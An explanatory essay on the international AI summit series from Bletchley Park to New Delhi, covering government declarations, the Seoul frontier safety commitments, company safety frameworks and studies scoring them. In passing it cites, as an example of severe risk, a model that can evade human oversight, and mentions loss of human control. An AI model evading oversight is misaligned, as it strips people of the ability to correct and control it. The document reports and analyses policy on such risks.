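# AI Summits and the Difficulty of a United Front Among Competing AI Developers

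## How AI summits work and what a united front would mean

An AI summit is an international meeting at which heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discuss artificial intelligence. It usually ends with governments endorsing a text their officials negotiated in advance. The United Kingdom held the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host another in 2028.

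The AI summits began with a focus on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Only a handful of developers train these models. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, but since 2023 governments have asked them to support shared safety rules. Whether they could form a united front depends partly on what a summit can produce and partly on what counts as a united front.

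### The host decides

No treaty founded the summit series, and it has no permanent secretariat to keep records and follow up on promises between meetings. The host chooses the guests, sets the agenda and runs the event. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) observes that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The memo draws on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, so it is a good guide to how the meetings ran up to January 2025. Two of its thirty authors work at Google DeepMind, which may have influenced its argument for giving companies a seat.

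A summit's host is not obliged to continue its predecessor's work, and the themes have changed between summits. *From Safety to Impact* (Ranjan, Bhandari and Bhatt, 2026) reports that the Bletchley Park summit dealt with existential risks, those that threaten humanity's survival, while the Paris summit included sustainability, the public interest and access to infrastructure.

Choosing the host is just as informal. The Swiss government offered Geneva in January 2026 and left the final decision to the New Delhi summit, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *AI Summit 2027* (2026). Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin then announced the Geneva summit there, in front of the Indian prime minister. Three Swiss ministries are now preparing the event under Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, at a cost of nearly 6 million francs. Sponsors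 may contribute, but they may not influence the strategy, the official agenda or the political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

Guest lists have grown with each change of theme. The British organisers wanted about 100 people at Bletchley Park. Matt Clifford, who led the planning, said they would invite only companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN (2023), a British technology news site. The final list was looser. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list includes 27 foreign governments, universities, campaign groups and international bodies, as well as companies ranging from OpenAI and Anthropic to Sony and the cybersecurity firm Darktrace. UKTN counted 40 industry organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States. More than 100 countries sent delegations to the later summit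 in New Delhi.

### Writing the text before anyone arrives

Leaders write little of a summit's final document themselves. Each relies on a "sherpa", a personal representative who prepares the summit with the other leaders' sherpas. An analysis in Worldcrunch explains that diplomats and experts usually work on the document for weeks and put square brackets around any passage they cannot agree on. By the opening day, only a few bracketed passages should remain for the leaders to settle.

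The wording of the New Delhi declaration was almost final before the leaders met. A revised draft went to European Union governments nine days earlier, on 10 February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The final version, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), corrects a few spelling and grammar errors and names the endorsing countries, for which the draft had only the letters A, B and C. India delayed the release by a day to collect more signatures, according to the Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration when it was released. The ministry's list has since grown to 90 countries and two organisations.

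Preparation can also fail, because a government can shape a text for weeks and still refuse to sign it. The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign at Paris. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says, citing the Times of London, that the American side had earlier reportedly insisted that the text leave out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations.

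One summit may produce several texts with different signatories. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and a day later 27 countries and the EU signed a ministers' statement, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024).

### How the series differs from the G7, the G20 and the Security Council

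Governments also discuss AI in older forums, which have fixed members.

| Forum | Members | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Whomever the host invites, companies included | Governments endorse declarations and companies make promises; nobody can enforce either |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the EU takes part | Leaders coordinate policy and issue statements without legal force |
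| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | As for the G7, with China, India, Russia and Brazil at the table |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries; China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States sit permanently and can each veto a resolution | It can adopt decisions that all UN members must carry out, including sanctions |

Much of the interest in the summit series comes from China's participation, since China trains frontier models but is outside the G7. It belongs to the G20, but that group deals mainly with the world economy. On the Security Council, China and the United States can each veto resolutions. The summit series has brought both countries and AI developers into discussions specifically about advanced AI, but only by producing texts that are not binding. Even a Security Council decision would bind states rather than companies, so each government would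 still have to impose it on its own developers through national law.

### Declarations, company promises and investment

News coverage tends to run together three things that come out of a summit.

A *declaration* is a text that governments endorse, normally without legal force. Companies do not sign it. The endorsers of the New Delhi declaration are countries, the EU and a UN fund for farming. They "take note" of a series of initiatives in it, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. A government gives up very little by signing such a text. The American delegation signed this one after its head, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Declarations still have some use because they give officials agreed wording to build on, as the Bletchley Declaration did for later texts.

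A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. The best-known example comes from Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to develop their models responsibly and to publish a safety framework stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the companies and gives the wording in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Other organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same title (2024). Voluntary commitments can also concern matters other than safety. The Asia Group, a consultancy, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others promised at New Delhi to improve how they measure AI's economic use.

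*Business announcements* are the third product of a summit. France announced more than €109 billion of investment around the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit* by CSIS, a Washington research institute. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the figure for New Delhi at $200 billion. Investors don't need a declaration to build a data centre, but they announce their plans at summits because the host and the press are there. Time described both meetings as trade fairs as much as diplomatic events.

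This last product helps to explain why companies attend a meeting whose main text they cannot sign. Their motives are less well documented than those of governments, but some are easy to infer. Executives meet the ministers who will regulate their companies and may buy from them, and they can argue against a rule before anyone drafts it. The New Delhi summit included a round table for chief executives and government leaders, with investment on its agenda. Velasco and colleagues add that high-level attention at the early summits gave developers' own safety teams more influence within their companies. They proposed observer status for developers in a future core group, which would formalize a role that companies already play.

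### The developers and the law over them

Most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is Elon Musk's company. Microsoft and Amazon train models and also rent computing power to other developers. All of these companies are subject primarily to American federal and state law. Google DeepMind began as a British company and has its headquarters in London, but it is owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent, so both countries have authority over it.

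Mistral, based in Paris, is subject to French and EU law, while Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, are subject to Chinese law. Alibaba and Tencent were on the guest list for the Bletchley Park summit, and Zhipu was among the sixteen companies at the Seoul summit.

A developer must obey the law in its home country and wherever it sells, so an American company with European customers has to follow EU rules for that business. The home government has more power over the company because its courts can reach the company's managers and much of its equipment. An agreement among the American developers would therefore fall mostly under US law. If the Chinese developers joined, two rival governments would have to allow the agreement.

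### Four degrees of joint position

A joint position is any stance that rival developers take together. It comes in four degrees, which require very different things of a company. For example, two hypothetical developers, Northlight and Calder, might both worry that their models could help someone design a dangerous virus.

1. *Appearing together.* The two chief executives sit on the same summit panel about biological risk. Neither endorses anything the other says.
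2. *Making parallel statements.* In the same week, each company publishes its own call for a law requiring tests for biological risk before a model's release. The calls resemble each other, and either company can revise its own without telling the other.
3. *Signing a common text.* Both companies put their names to one page asking for that law. A company that changes its mind now has to disown its signature in public.
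4. *Accepting obligations to one another.* Northlight and Calder agree that neither will release a model that fails a specified test, and that each may send an inspector to the other.

Verification means that others check whether a developer or country is keeping a commitment. The first two degrees don't need it, since a video or web page shows that the event took place. A common text needs it only if the signatories promise to do something. For example, a promise that "we will test every model" would require a great deal of checking, while a statement that "we favour a testing law" would only require confirming who signed it.

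Obligations between rivals nearly always need verification. Suppose Calder delays a model that fails the test, while Northlight quietly releases one that also failed. Calder loses customers because it kept its word. Since it can foresee this, it has little reason to sign unless it can find out what Northlight is doing. The agreement must also comply with competition law, which prohibits deals between rivals that restrict competition.

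By this scale the Seoul commitments are a common text. Sixteen companies accepted the same wording, but each made its promise to the public, and none gained a right to hold another to it. A civil society group checked the companies after the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit, and found that six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. These uneven results suggest why verification is useful. Outsiders could check part of the promise by looking for a document each company had agreed to publish, but it would be much harder to check whether a company had secretly begun to train a larger model.

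### Why governments want the developers to agree

Officials writing rules for frontier AI know less about it than the companies they want to regulate. The developers know what an unreleased model can do, which tests give reliable results and how long those tests take. Gill judged after the Bletchley Park summit, in the Institute for Government comment *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, that governments were "still playing catch-up" with a technology driven by commercial and technical forces. Governments get some information about the models by asking for it. In 2023, according to Time, several developers agreed to give a new British government body priority access to their models for safety testing, but companies that grant access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

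A single holdout can make a shared rule harder to pass and enforce. Suppose four developers accept a rule that outsiders must test each model before release, and a fifth rejects it. The fifth can tell legislators that the tests do not work, and few legislators are equipped to judge. The other four begin to worry about losing customers while they wait for results, and their support weakens. If the rule passes anyway, regulators have to apply it to a company that disputes their findings and holds most of the evidence. A holdout in another country may also persuade its government to stay out of any international version of the rule.

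Velasco and colleagues make a milder form of this case, arguing that a summit with companies present gains technical knowledge and a better chance of having its decisions carried out. They also give the opposing argument that leaving companies out affirms the role of states. That objection has some force because if every developer must agree, each one has a veto, and the text they can all sign may require only what the least willing developer already does. Banks and drug makers follow many rules they opposed because a regulator can inspect and fine them. A summit has no such regulator, so it depends on developers' consent far more than a parliament does.

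## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024: the first shared safety texts

Developers were signing shared texts about safety months before the first summit. The *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. It was a joint position, but an undemanding one, because the signatories did not promise to do anything.

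Two months later the White House obtained actual promises. These are separate from the White House accord of 2026. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of signing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023, eight more companies in September, and Apple in July 2024.

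The companies made eight commitments. They would have people attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share what they learned about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would reward outsiders for reporting flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments were to hold until regulation on the same subjects came into force.

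The July version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, so a company whose new model only matched GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, had no obligations for that model. The September version closed this gap by comparing each company's new models with its own previous best.

Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association for frontier AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In 2025 the Forum announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Of the texts described here, this agreement comes closest to an obligation between rivals, but outsiders cannot tell how much anyone discloses under it. In February 2026 the Forum reported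 that members had shared such information but did not specify which companies or what kind, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023, and New Zealand joined a year later. The list in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Nigeria. The UK government's press release announcing the declaration (2023) named the two rivals, the United States and China, in its first sentence.

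In the declaration, the governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or loss of human control. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying disinformation. They assigned developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments' own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies in response, which might differ from country to country.

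Like the later summit declarations, this one binds nobody, which probably explains how China and the United States could both accept it.

A smaller group discussed testing the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as ten countries, the EU, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Neither China's government nor any Chinese company took part. The hosts issued a chair's statement summarising what the participants had accepted. Developers acknowledged a responsibility to test their models. Governments acknowledged a growing role in ensuring that outsiders also test the models built in their countries, both before and after release, and planned to share results with other countries where that was safe.

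The participants set no deadline for companies to hand over models and no minimum time for the tests, and they did not settle what should happen if a model failed. This had become a practical problem by late April 2024, when three of the four major developers that had promised the British testers early access had yet to provide it, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

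### The institutes and the scientific report

Those testers worked for the UK AI Safety Institute, which Britain launched at the summit as the first government body of its kind. Its first task was to have tests ready for the models due in 2024. The United States set up its own institute soon afterwards, and Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed memoranda giving the American institute direct access to their models. Leaders backed cooperation between such bodies in an annex to the Seoul Declaration of May 2024. An international network of institutes first met in San Francisco that November, with ten members, including the EU, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

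According to a ministerial text on the UK Parliament website, the Bletchley Park hosts also commissioned a review of the "State of the Science" under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim edition came out in time for the Seoul summit, where states resolved to support further editions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, appeared shortly before the Paris summit. Governments can use the report without agreeing on how to respond to its findings, which makes it easier to sustain than a shared policy.

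### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

Governments endorsed two texts in Seoul, but China did not endorse either. The first, the leaders' declaration, mostly affirmed cooperation. In the second, ministers set themselves the harder task of developing shared thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a severe risk might be a model that helps someone acquire a chemical weapon or one that can evade human oversight.

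Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Nvidia and Magic from the United States and MiniMax and 01.AI from China joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported. Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed.

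The full text, which AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under paragraph I, each company commits to assessing the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under paragraph II, it sets thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It should take advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate, and explain how it chose the thresholds. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one. Paragraph III covers the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds.

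Paragraph IV covers cases where safeguards prove inadequate. A company may continue to develop and release a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. If no safeguard can reduce the risk that far, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". No summit text from 2023 or 2024 contains a stronger promise, and this one makes no exception for what competitors are doing.

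Its weakness is that each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it. The two imaginary developers, Northlight and Calder, might choose different thresholds. Northlight might call a model intolerable if it could help a biology student make a known virus, while Calder might do so only if it could help an expert design a new one. Calder could then release a model that Northlight would have to withhold, without either company breaking its commitment.

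The other four paragraphs cover maintaining the safety work and disclosing it. Companies agree to keep improving their methods (V) and to assign staff and resources to the work (VI). They will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They will share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments (VII). They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks (VIII). Each company had to publish its safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

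Each company made these promises only to the public, so none has to warn the others when a model crosses a threshold, and there is no procedure for complaints. The definition of frontier AI covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company well behind the leaders could argue that most of the paragraphs do not yet apply to it, although every signatory promised to publish a framework.

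### Scoring the White House promises

Neither the White House nor the Seoul hosts arranged for anyone to check whether companies kept their commitments. Outside researchers have tried to check using published documents.

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight White House commitments to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. A company got a point only if it had published evidence of meeting the indicator by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were vague. It is hard to decide, for example, what counts as "advancing privacy".

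The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 37%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored 13%.

The average score was highest for marking AI-generated sound and images, at 92%, but several companies got full marks because they make no such models. It was lowest for protecting model weights, at about 17%, with eleven of the sixteen companies scoring zero. Those companies may have kept their protections secret rather than neglected them, since they had never promised to publish their security arrangements and have good reasons not to. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed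 that they shared non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. This result can't be credited to the Forum, because all six were also among the seven companies that signed in the first round, and they are some of the largest and most closely watched in the industry. The study could not measure what any of them would have done without signing.

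### Who published a safety framework

Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories appear to have published a framework by the Paris deadline. The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, rated six companies fully compliant and four partly compliant in its tracker. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, also includes ten of the original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing comparable.

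Nvidia and Magic brought the number of companies with published frameworks to twelve, and it was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). None of the three Chinese signatories was among them. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral had still not published frameworks by June 2026. So although companies on both sides of the US–China rivalry signed the Seoul text, only those on one side have published frameworks.

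A company can publish a framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. One researcher scored three of the groups and another scored the fourth, and two more checked the results for consistency. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

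The median score was 18%. The benchmark came from industries with decades of practice, so low scores are less damning than they look. A framework that combined the best clauses found among the twelve would score 54%, which is a more telling comparison because it reflects what the companies have shown to be possible. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some caution.

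The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade nine developers using evidence gathered up to June 2026. The table shows the panel's grades for safety frameworks beside the two sets of scores. A dash means the study did not cover the company.

| Company | White House promises, Wang and colleagues | Safety framework, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
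| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | – | 24% | – |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – |
| xAI | – | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – |
| Magic | – | 11% | – |
| Naver | – | 10% | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | No framework | D− |
| Mistral | – | No framework | F |

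Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three measures. The percentages in the first two columns are on different scales, but a plausible reason for the drop between them is that a company could earn a point on the White House measure by publishing evidence that it did something relevant, while scoring well with Stelling and colleagues required it to say in advance exactly what it would do.

The frameworks fall furthest short of the Seoul text on thresholds, which are central to it. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it will accept in terms that an outsider could check. The companies' documents also lack the shared thresholds that ministers hoped for. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI aims to prevent events that kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of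 billions of dollars in damage, while Google DeepMind gives no number.

These studies compare documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety report, although its framework had promised to share test results. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how an outside reviewer with access to the company could check whether it keeps its promises. The reviewer could grade each promise as written, but vague promises leave too much open to interpretation. Alternatively, the company could first turn each promise into controls, which are specific steps that the reviewer can check, as auditors already do in finance.

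### Promises that depend on competitors

Several developers have weakened their frameworks since publishing them. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025 the company promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. The August version also dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. In the same year Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function". It also allowed itself to justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose. Neither company explained these changes, although the Seoul text requires published reasons.

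GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if a model was about to reach a more dangerous level of capability before adequate safeguards were in place. A later revision allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones reached that level first, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic explained its reasons at length. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

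The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own. It also has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Anthropic's promise to consider pausing, depending on what rivals do, is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, an unconditional promise not to develop an unacceptably dangerous model. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain themselves, which Anthropic did, but this permission covers how companies meet the commitments, not the commitments themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word.

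Other leading developers have moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect dropped its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had weakened its own. This could start a downward spiral. If Meta restricts only models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, a rival's reckless release can lift the restriction, because Meta's model would no longer be the only one that enables it.

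One reasonable argument for conditional promises is that a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer, since someone else will release the dangerous model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum has similarly argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. A conditional promise can also be the start of an agreement. If Anthropic and OpenAI would each keep stricter safeguards provided the other did too, their aims are compatible. But the Seoul text gave them no way to accept each other's conditions or to check that the other was meeting them.

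### The case for voluntary texts and the case against

One advantage of voluntary texts is speed. The Seoul summit came only six months after Bletchley Park, and nine months later ten of the original signatories had published a framework. By contrast, the EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, more than four years after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. Companies in different countries can also agree to voluntary texts more easily. Zhipu and OpenAI accepted the same wording in Seoul, although they answer to different governments.

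The texts also gave people a common vocabulary. Once several companies had published thresholds and safeguards under similar headings, researchers could compare them and legislators could borrow from them. GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office.

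Some supporters of the Seoul commitments had hoped for regulation from the start. In the UK government's announcement, Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Bengio said regulation would obviously have to accompany them.

Critics can argue that the Seoul summit changed less than it seems to have. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies in 2023, so in Seoul they were promising something they had already done. The commitments may have had more effect on companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, whose frameworks came later, though the approach of European regulation could also explain those frameworks. Wang and colleagues add that a public promise can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. They also expect voluntary measures to work worst where companies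 have to act together, because nobody can force reluctant companies to join. The retreat from unilateral pauses is consistent with that expectation.

Turning the promises into law solves only part of the problem. California can hold a company to its own framework, but the company writes the framework and can revise it. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, and that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A developer that replaces "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing" therefore also reduces its risk of a fine.

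## Paris and New Delhi, 2025 to 2026: the move from safety to investment

At Seoul, ministers gave themselves until the next summit to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. That summit took place at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government called it the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. President Emmanuel Macron chaired it with Narendra Modi, the prime minister of India, which would host the following summit.

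The Paris summit was also far bigger than its predecessors. CSIS counted more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and around 100 side events over ten days. CSIS judged that the size made consensus much harder but served France's aim of attracting investors.

Competition for that investment had just become fiercer. Shortly before the summit, DeepSeek had released a model that matched the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, said the release had intensified the focus on geopolitical rivalry. In January, President Donald Trump had announced Stargate, a data-centre venture between OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank that was due to grow to $500 billion, according to Fox News (2025). OpenAI executives said that in private meetings government leaders were more interested in getting data centres built at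 home than in discussing safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). OpenAI had an interest in saying so because it is in the data-centre business, but the sums governments announced in Paris support its executives' account.

### What the Paris declaration said

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is short and covers only civil uses of AI. Its signatories affirmed six priorities:

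- widening access to AI, to reduce the gap between countries that have digital technology and those that lack it
- keeping AI open, transparent, ethical, safe and trustworthy
- encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration
- steering AI's effects on work in a good direction
- making AI sustainable
- coordinating international governance

The practical measures were modest. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and recognised a need for a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

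Safety has one short paragraph of its own, which commends the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and notes the voluntary commitments that companies made there, without describing them. The signatories specifically promise to keep addressing only one risk, the one to "information integrity", which roughly means the spread of false information. There is no mention of the thresholds promised at Seoul, or of three subjects that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park, namely dangerous capabilities, loss of human control and testing models before release.

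The list of signatories contains 57 countries, including China, India, Japan, Brazil and Canada, plus the European Commission, the African Union's commission and the UN. Some press counts give 60 or 61, partly because they include regional blocs. Unusually for a summit declaration, several organisations that are not governments also signed, though none of the leading developers did. Those that signed include the European consumer group BEUC and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models.

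### Why two governments refused

The United States never formally explained its refusal. The Law Gazette, a British legal magazine, noted that it had declined to set out its reasons. CSIS heard that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This fits the earlier report that they had wanted existential risk, environmental impact and the UN left out. The final text does omit existential risk, but it refers several times to the UN and makes sustainability a priority, so Washington seems to have got one of its three wishes. (The French may have been happy to grant that one, given the summit they were planning.)

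The United Kingdom did explain its refusal to sign, after some delay. A spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later a minister, Twycross (2025), gave a member of the House of Lords the same reasons in almost the same words. The spokesperson and the minister both added that Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

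Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. According to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, Downing Street denied this, and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed not to know the American position. But the timing was awkward, because the United States was about to impose tariffs on British steel. UKAI, a trade body for the British AI industry, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign, partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

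Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. That is fair, but the government objected mainly to what the declaration left out, and a comparison with the Bletchley Declaration makes the gap clear. It is less clear how refusing to sign would fill it. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact thought that Britain was undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe AI. The stated reason and the suspected one could both be true, and no public evidence shows how much each mattered.

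Britain and the United States refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought the text dealt too lightly with security, while the United States apparently thought it contained too much global governance. A redraft that satisfied Britain might well have pushed the United States further away.

### Vance's speech and the European reply

Vice President JD Vance gave the American view on the second day, in his first speech abroad since taking office. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) summarises the four priorities he listed: keeping American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias from AI and making sure that growth helps workers.

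Vance argued that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", and hoped to see a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations. He singled out two European laws, linking the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, to censorship and saying that the EU's data protection regulation burdened small companies. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

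Vance also used his speech to tell other countries not to buy from China, whose vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away. He warned that countries which partner with authoritarian regimes were "chaining" themselves to a master that wants to seize their information infrastructure. Zhang's own speech had offered to work with other countries on both development and security. At the earlier summit at Bletchley Park, the British hosts had been proud of getting the American and Chinese governments to endorse the same text.

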